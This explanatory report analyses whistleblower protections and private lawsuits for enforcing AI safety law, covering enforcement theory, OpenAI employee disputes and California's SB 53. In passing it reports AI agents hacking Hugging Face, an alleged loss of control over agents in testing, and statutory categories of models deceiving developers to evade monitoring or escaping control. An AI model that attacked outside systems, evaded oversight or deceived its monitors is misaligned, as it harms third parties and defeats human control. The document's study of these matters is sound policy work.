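# Whistleblower protections and private lawsuits as ways to enforce AI safety law

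## Who can enforce an AI safety law, and why involve employees and private plaintiffs?

Whistleblower protections and private lawsuits are two ways to enforce a law without relying only on the government. They matter for AI because California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents. If a company breaks one of these laws, the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue. Some AI laws also forbid companies to punish whistleblowers, people inside or close to an organisation who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Other American laws, such as those on fraud and securities, give private people a larger role in enforcement and pay them for it.

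### Five routes to enforcement

| Route | Who sues | Who gets the money | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement | An attorney general or other government body | The state | The company broke the statute |
| Retaliation claim | An employee or former employee | The employee | The employee made a report that the law protects, and the employer punished the employee for it |
| Private right of action | A person whom the violation injured | That person | The company broke the statute and, usually, the breach caused the injury |
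| Qui tam suit | A private person, on the government's behalf | The government, less a share for the person who sued | The company broke the statute; the person suing need not have suffered any harm |
| Reward for tips | A government agency, using the tip | The government, which pays the tipster a share | The agency proves the violation; the tipster must meet the programme's conditions |

The state enforces the safety duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A large developer that fails to report an incident, or departs from its own published safety framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, according to the text reprinted in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

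A retaliation claim concerns the employee's job. The employee's report must qualify as a protected disclosure, which means that its content, its recipient and the employee's grounds for making it must all meet conditions in the law. A statute that creates a private right of action allows private persons to sue over violations of it. If the legislature has withheld that right, an injured person has to rely on general law, such as negligence law.

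Qui tam suits and rewards for tips can both pay an insider part of what the government recovers, but they differ in who decides whether to bring a case. In a qui tam suit, the insider files the case, as the American University Law Review's overview *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains. An insider who sends in a tip gives the evidence to an agency, which decides whether to bring a case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, runs a programme that rewards tips. A California privacy bill of February 2026, AB 2021, proposed a similar one. The state's privacy agency would choose which complaints to pursue, and a whistleblower with a lawyer could receive 15 to 33 percent of what the agency collected, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026).

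### What regulators lack

An attorney general who wants to police an AI developer is short of information and short of staff.

Much of what matters for safety happens before a model's release, in tests whose results the company can keep largely to itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index of how much the major developers disclose. On average, they scored 31% for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15% for disclosing the effects of models once in use. The index covers only public disclosure. A regulator with legal powers can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for.

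Employees have inside knowledge of AI companies' systems. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that the companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and had only weak duties to share it with governments. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the expertise to identify its risks.

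How much insiders would reveal is harder to say. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. These figures are at best a loose guide for AI, because fraud leaves invoices and ledgers, while an employee's judgement that a model is dangerous may rest on a handful of test results that colleagues interpret differently.

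Bommasani and colleagues describe government enforcement resources as limited, and an attorney general's staff must also enforce every other state law. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

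The five routes do not relieve these shortages equally. Protection against retaliation and rewards for tips bring information to the state, which must still investigate and sue. Ganz and Koch warn that an agency without technical expertise may respond weakly to reports. A private right of action adds lawyers at no cost to the agency, but an injured outsider usually knows no more about the company's internal tests than the regulator does. A qui tam suit can supply both an informed insider and a lawyer, which explains much of its appeal and why it worries companies.

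### When private enforcement works and when it overshoots

Economists have studied this division of labour since the 1970s. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell compared two ways to control dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after it happens, while regulation imposes safety rules beforehand. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on four things: whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, how likely the party is to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

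For frontier AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. The threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models better than any official does. Lawsuits over harm also cost little until somebody is hurt. But an AI-assisted attack could do more damage than the developer can pay for, and the victims of an engineered disease might never trace it to a particular model. A company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes will take too little care. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that neither tool alone gives the right level of care under such conditions, and that society generally does better using both.

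That leaves open who should enforce the rules. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) with a model in which this arrangement produces too much enforcement.

Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm and the authorities catch one violator in ten. A fine of $1 million would then deter too few, because a company would expect to pay only $100,000 on average. A fine of $10 million restores the balance. The state could instead catch more violators and fine each one less, but investigators cost money, so the cheaper policy is a high fine and few investigators. Now let private firms keep the fine. They see a prize of $10 million and will spend up to that amount to win a case over $1 million of harm. In the model, firms keep entering until

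*fA = rR*

where *f* is the fine, *A* the number of convictions, *R* the quantity of investigators and other resources the firms hire, and *r* the price of each unit. The left side is what the industry earns and the right side what it spends. Raising the fine therefore draws in more effort per offender, when the purpose of the high fine was to save that effort. The state could lower the fine to cool this off, but a lower fine also deters less. Landes and Posner show that even at the best fine the state could choose for a private system, the enforcers catch a larger share of violators than is worth the cost.

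One way to limit enforcement is to pay the enforcer less than the fine. Landes and Posner interpreted the federal tax authority's reward for informers this way, since at the time it could not exceed 10 percent of the extra tax collected. They thought the tight budgets of public agencies limited enforcement similarly.

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. It compares private firms with a public enforcer that already works at the best possible level, a standard that an attorney general's office with few AI specialists is unlikely to meet. It also assumes that public and private enforcers spend the same amount to detect a violation, but an employee who sat in the meeting where managers dropped a safety test spent almost nothing to learn of it. The theorem is therefore more a warning about large bounties and hired investigators than about insiders who report what they know.

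Overshooting is also not a great danger when nobody has to search for the offender. The victim of a broken contract or a car accident usually knows who was responsible, and Landes and Posner suggest that this helps explain why the law leaves enforcement in such cases to victims. The offender is easy to identify in some AI cases too. For example, a family that blames a chatbot for a relative's injury knows which chatbot it was. But a skipped safety test has no victim yet, and outsiders can't see it.

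Another drawback of private enforcers is that they do not overlook trivial breaches. Legislatures cannot write rules that cover only the conduct they mean to forbid, and a public agency can correct for that by declining to prosecute. If a developer files an incident report one day after SB 53's 15-day deadline, the Attorney General can let it pass, but a plaintiff who stood to keep the penalty would have a financial incentive to sue.

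There can also be too few private suits. A person deciding whether to sue compares the likely award with the legal bill. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, pointed out that plaintiffs therefore ignore the costs they impose on others, which leads to too many suits, and the benefit to everyone else when a suit makes companies more careful, which leads to too few. Someone with a $20,000 loss and a $30,000 legal bill will not sue, even if the case would have prevented a hundred similar injuries. Whether there are too many or too few suits overall depends on the size of awards and on who pays the lawyers, and theory alone cannot settle it for AI.

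### Dangers that break no law

Imagine an engineer who tests an unreleased model and comes to believe it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Nobody has used it that way, and no rule forbids companies from training such a model. She tells a government official, and the company fires her.

California's general whistleblower statute might not protect the engineer. It covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation, as quoted in *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide by the advocacy group Encode. The engineer has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, but the danger may not involve a violation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks this as the most important gap in the California statute, and the signatories of the 2024 letter made the same complaint about ordinary whistleblower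 law. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. SB 53 has since made this unlawful for large developers, but a developer's safety framework may not cover the danger the engineer found.

Law tends to lag behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. In 2005, courts were still working out whether the services that followed it were legal. After a disaster, a prosecutor might well find a broad criminal statute that fits an AI company's conduct, but that is little help to an employee who has to decide beforehand whether she will lose her job if she makes a report.

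The usual remedy is to protect reports of danger even if no law was broken. Federal employees are already protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and Ganz and Koch identify a few states with a similar rule. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the test to AI companies, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

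Even this test may be hard to pass. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might run a project to build human-level AI, notes that experts disagree widely about the risks and that nobody can predict when they will arise. If the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will misuse the model, it is unclear whether the danger is "substantial and specific". The paper describes a looser proposal, which would protect an employee who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

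Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law would let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor. They approve of the federal bill's limits, which protect reports to officials or within the company but not to the press, and they accept that highly speculative fears will probably go unprotected. The limit on recipients seems to provide most of the protection for trade secrets. A secret told in confidence to an attorney general is unlikely to reach a rival, so a legislature could relax the test of danger if it kept the list of recipients short.

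### Suing over the punishment and suing over the violation

When people ask whether an AI law "lets employees sue", they may be asking whether employees can sue over retaliation, or whether anyone besides the state can sue over the safety violation itself. SB 53 lets certain employees sue over retaliation, but it has no private right of action for noncompliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes.

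Suppose SB 53 covers the engineer's job and she reported to the Attorney General. If she sued over her firing, she would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of the kind the statute covers, and that her report contributed to the firing. She would not have to prove that the model was actually dangerous or that the company had broken any safety rule. If she won, she would receive compensation for her losses from the firing, but the company could still release the model unchanged.

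The Attorney General could win a penalty for an unreported incident even if no employee had lost a job over it, and the engineer would receive none of the money. A member of the public whom the model later injured could not sue under SB 53, though the statute leaves other legal rights intact.

The distinction also matters to concerns about opportunistic claims, which are brought for their settlement value with little regard to whether anyone broke the law. A private right of action can allow every user of a product to sue, while a retaliation claim is available only to a worker who made a report and then suffered for it. Such a worker can still bring a weak case, for example by filing a report shortly before an expected dismissal, but far fewer people can bring a retaliation claim at all.

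## What has happened to AI company employees who raised safety concerns?

Most publicly known cases come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The main dispute in 2024 was over contracts that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and in 2026 it was over dismissals.

### The exit agreements of 2024

AI researchers receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, after a set period of work. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper, as quoted by Futurism, thought was likely worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade people to acknowledge that it existed.

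The ban on disclosing the agreement made its other terms harder to resist. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI gave some employees only a week to accept the terms or forfeit their equity. Those employees would want to ask former colleagues what they had done, but colleagues who had signed could not say so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, wrote that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's lobbying and communications teams had growing influence over such publications. OpenAI did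 not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the equity clause. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reported that Piper then published documents from April 2023, bearing Altman's signature, that set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave it wide powers. Within days OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

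Both sides therefore agree that the clause existed but disagree about what Altman knew. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but it doesn't prove that he read every clause. In a 2025 sworn statement supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, former researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to staff about the agreements, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

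Altman said that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but a threat to take equity can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it. The threat also didn't depend on firing anyone, so a law that only forbade companies to fire whistleblowers would not have protected Kokotajlo, who had already resigned.

### The Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's reversal left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they asked AI companies to make four commitments:

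1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

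The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, and depends on a distinction between confidential information and trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, defined trade secrets as information that would help somebody replicate a system and make the company lose its competitive advantage. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no advantage over rivals. On this view, an employee could reveal that managers had cut a safety test short, but could not publish the model's design.

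The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public, which goes further than the pending federal bill. They did not say who would decide whether the other channels had failed, and an employee and an employer would probably disagree about that.

Seven people signed by name, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at one of the companies. The four signatories who then worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. This suggests that they saw a real risk of being punished, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished them.

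### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had filed a complaint with it alleging that the company had illegally imposed restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms, according to the Press Herald (2024). An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. A broad enough nondisclosure clause can break that rule even if the employee's concern is unrelated to securities.

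Members of Congress took up the matter within weeks. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements and about a Washington Post report that the company had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson had told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch was stressful for staff. Whistleblower Network News reported that five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, also asked Altman about agreements that might stop employees from going to regulators. In their letter, published by Schatz's office, the senators asked whether OpenAI banned retaliation and provided channels for whistleblowers, as its code of conduct required its suppliers to do.

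The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so it could examine and drop a complaint without the public knowing. The filing shows that some insiders believed the agreements were unlawful, but it does not establish that they were right.

### Dismissals over leaks and misconduct

When a company fires someone who has raised concerns, it nearly always gives another reason. In spring 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he was fired after he sent the board a memo about the company's security, an account the blogger Zvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*.

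In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had committed sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Nothing on record shows that she was dismissed because of her opposition, and an employee who objects to a product may also face a genuine complaint from a colleague. Even if she could prove that her objection cost her the job, an AI safety law might not help her, since SB 53 was written to address mass-casualty dangers, which are very different from a dispute over sexual content.

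News of her dismissal came out in February, in the same week as several resignations. An OpenAI researcher left over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These people made their warnings public, but their departures are weak evidence of retaliation, because someone who resigns in protest has usually suffered no punishment to sue over.

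### The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

The best-documented case is that of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them around 1 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, traces the dispute to two arguments inside the company that summer.

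One was about how future models should reason. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in a "chain of thought", which people can read to check what a model is doing. Some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it within OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

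The other argument was about outside scrutiny. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak joined the team that worked with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

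On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began searching for the source. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

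The researchers say OpenAI put none of its reasons in writing. The table below combines what they told the Journal with their public posts, which NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
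| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | He was the technical contact for METR's inquiry, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI's public explanation has been consistent but general. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes its first statement, which said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company repeated that they had violated clear policies. OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with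 an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

Both sides agree that there was a leak investigation, a search of personal phones and three dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled or whom they gave it to. There may be an innocent reason for that, since describing a leaked secret in detail would leak it again. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Before the dismissals, one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Balesni himself has wondered whether the cause was a badly run investigation combined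 with "paranoia and lack of sleep", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders saying that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and let its safety staff talk to researchers elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with these recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns.

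The claim that colleagues are frightened comes from people with a grievance, and the colleagues themselves have not spoken publicly. It is still plausible, whatever OpenAI's motive was, because staff who see three people lose their jobs after talking to outsiders, and don't know which rule the three broke, have good reason to stop talking to outsiders.

### What followed the October dismissals

No lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three researchers is publicly known. If one of them sued, a court would have to decide which of their conversations the law protects. Balesni's talk with a board member and Korbak's internal warnings about access look like reports within the company. METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a government body, so a law that protects only internal reports and reports to officials might not cover what a researcher told METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR in.

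*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. As members of the House minority, they cannot compel him to answer.

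The lawmakers also cited New York Times reporting that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the failure was that nobody acted on the warning. A ban on retaliation helps with that only if employees feel safe enough to take the same warning to a regulator.

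California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit seeks penalties and an end to unsafe testing, and does not depend on the researchers' dismissals. But his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* illustrates why a regulator might want help from insiders. In this new case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it still answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

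### What companies promise voluntarily

AI companies have made some promises that resemble the requests in the 2024 letter. OpenAI has released most former staff from the exit terms and published a policy on how employees can raise concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

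The October dismissals exposed a gap in such policies over what employees may tell outside evaluators whom the company has let in. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for this. Anthropic announced one such rule in October 2026, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. According to the Journal, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories that it considered likely to leak, including model architectures. Those are reasonable to keep secret, but Balesni and his colleagues were worried about new architectures, so employees could not raise the same concern with METR under Anthropic's rule either. OpenAI has run a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

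Promises like these can still help, because it is harder to accuse employees of breaking an unwritten rule when they can point to a written one. But the company writes the policy, investigates alleged breaches, decides the punishment, and can change the policy later.

### How far the cases can be generalised

These few cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies punish people who raise concerns. Nearly all of them come from OpenAI, but that could be because it treats dissenters worse, has more of them or gets more attention from reporters. The public also hears mainly from people who are willing to speak to journalists. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees who signed it from mentioning the agreement, which kept their cases out of the public record. Nobody counts the employees who raised a concern, got a fair hearing and carried on working, either.

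The cases mainly show how a company can put pressure on its staff. It can threaten their equity, bind them to secrecy, search their phones for contact with outsiders, or dismiss them under an unexplained confidentiality rule. A whistleblower law that dealt only with openly retaliatory firings would not cover most of these methods.

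## What does California's SB 53 protect, and what does it leave out?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Developers' safety duties are in the Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The two parts define some of the same terms differently, which affects who gets protection.

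### Reports of violations and reports of danger

California now protects any AI company employee who reports a violation of law. Only a "covered employee", whose job deals with serious safety risks, is also protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The protection for reporting violations comes from California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 made that statute more useful to AI company employees by creating duties whose violation they can report. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models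 internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

If a company announces that outside experts tested a new model for biological risks, any employee who knows the test never took place can report the false statement to the Attorney General with protection from retaliation, whatever their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this increase in what employees can report as the law's major success.

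Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

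- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

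To be protected by SB 53, an engineer who fears that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would need grounds for believing that the model's help is at expert level, that one attack could hurt more than 50 people, and that the same instructions are not already on the internet. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, warns that companies use such qualifications to narrow a law in court.

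SB 53 can protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before it has harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that employees generally get protection only once someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but the law uses that term to determine who is a covered employee and what companies must report.

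### Who counts as a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or alters or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
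3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of which employees SB 53 protects. On the broad reading, the law covers anyone who works on information security, because protecting the company's data includes protecting the model weights. That could be a substantial share of the staff. On the narrow reading, the law covers only the safety team, or only the team members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

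The text supports arguments for both broad and narrow readings of the whistleblower protections. The act directs courts to construe it liberally. The Labor Code also counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss, while the Business and Professions Code requires death or bodily injury, so the legislature may have wanted the whistleblower sections to reach further. But an earlier version of the bill protected any employee, and the legislature had little reason to change this to "covered employee" unless it meant to exclude many employees.

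An engineer who tests models for biological risks is covered under either reading. A security engineer is covered only under the broad reading, and a product designer who happens to see the same test results is probably not covered.

Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice once a year. A company that sends written notices has to decide who should get them, and an employee who received one could later use it as evidence that the company considered her covered.

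### Where an employee can take a report

A covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to a person with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

"Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, because another section requires the Attorney General to send California's legislature a yearly summary of these reports. Luskin finds it unclear whether the term means the state or the federal one, but the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less certain whether a member of Congress would count as one.

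Journalists are not on the list, so SB 53 would not protect the engineer for calling a newspaper, even if she thought an attack was days away and the Attorney General had ignored her. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on it either, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could not base an SB 53 claim on what they told METR.

Both Luskin and the institute criticise the law for not guaranteeing confidentiality to employees who go to the state. However, covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature or other agencies.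 The office must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the statute does not list the employee's identity among these considerations.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have been unlawful to the extent that it stopped these employees from going to the Attorney General. A company can still ask staff not to criticise it in the press.

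### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

OpenAI's executives reportedly set aside warnings before the July attack. The quarterly rule could have helped, because warnings sent through this channel would have reached the directors within about three months.

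The anonymous reporting channel may be less anonymous than it sounds. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the statute does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier when only a few people can use the channel. The statute requires a "reasonable" process but does not define the word, so a company could have its own lawyers run the channel, even though their duty is to the company.

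The institute also found that an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. For example, a junior researcher might misread a chart and sincerely report that a model has been deceiving its monitors, when a careful look would have shown a software fault. He would have used the channel properly, but if the company identified and fired him, he might have no claim under SB 53. A company could fix this by promising not to punish good-faith reports, but the law does not require it to.

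### Dangers and workers the law misses

SB 53 does not protect an employee who fears that a model will kill or seriously injure 50 or fewer people, unless the company is also breaking a law. Forecasts are rarely precise enough for the exact cutoff to matter, and an employee could reasonably argue that an accident that might kill 49 people might also kill 60. The threshold is a bigger obstacle for someone who has found a fault that would probably kill five.

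Harm spread over many incidents does not count either. The institute warns that if a model threatened hundreds of deaths at different times and through separate channels, the risk might not be reportable. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said at a September 2025 hearing that models had tried to get children to commit suicide and that this might or might not fall within the bill's definitions. It probably doesn't, because each death would be a separate incident.

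The cause of the harm matters too. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. So if a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospital computers and 200 patients died, an employee who had predicted this could not have reported it as a catastrophic risk. The law sets no such condition for weapons, so the employee's warning could have qualified if the gang had used the model to make a nerve agent.

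Contracted red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour so that the company can fix it, are often well placed to notice such risks. But SB 53 protects employees, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that it does not cover third-party red-teamers and auditors. Some contractors might still have a case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* points to California's broad definitions of "employee" and its joint-employer rules. A tester who is paid by an agency but works full-time under the developer's managers could argue that the developer employs her too, though a researcher at an independent evaluator could not.

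### What a fired employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

An employee who sues can also ask for an injunction early in the case, such as an order restoring her job until the court decides. The court must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees out of using their rights, and an appeal by the company does not suspend the order. This could be valuable to a safety researcher, because on the day she is fired she loses access to the model she was worried about.

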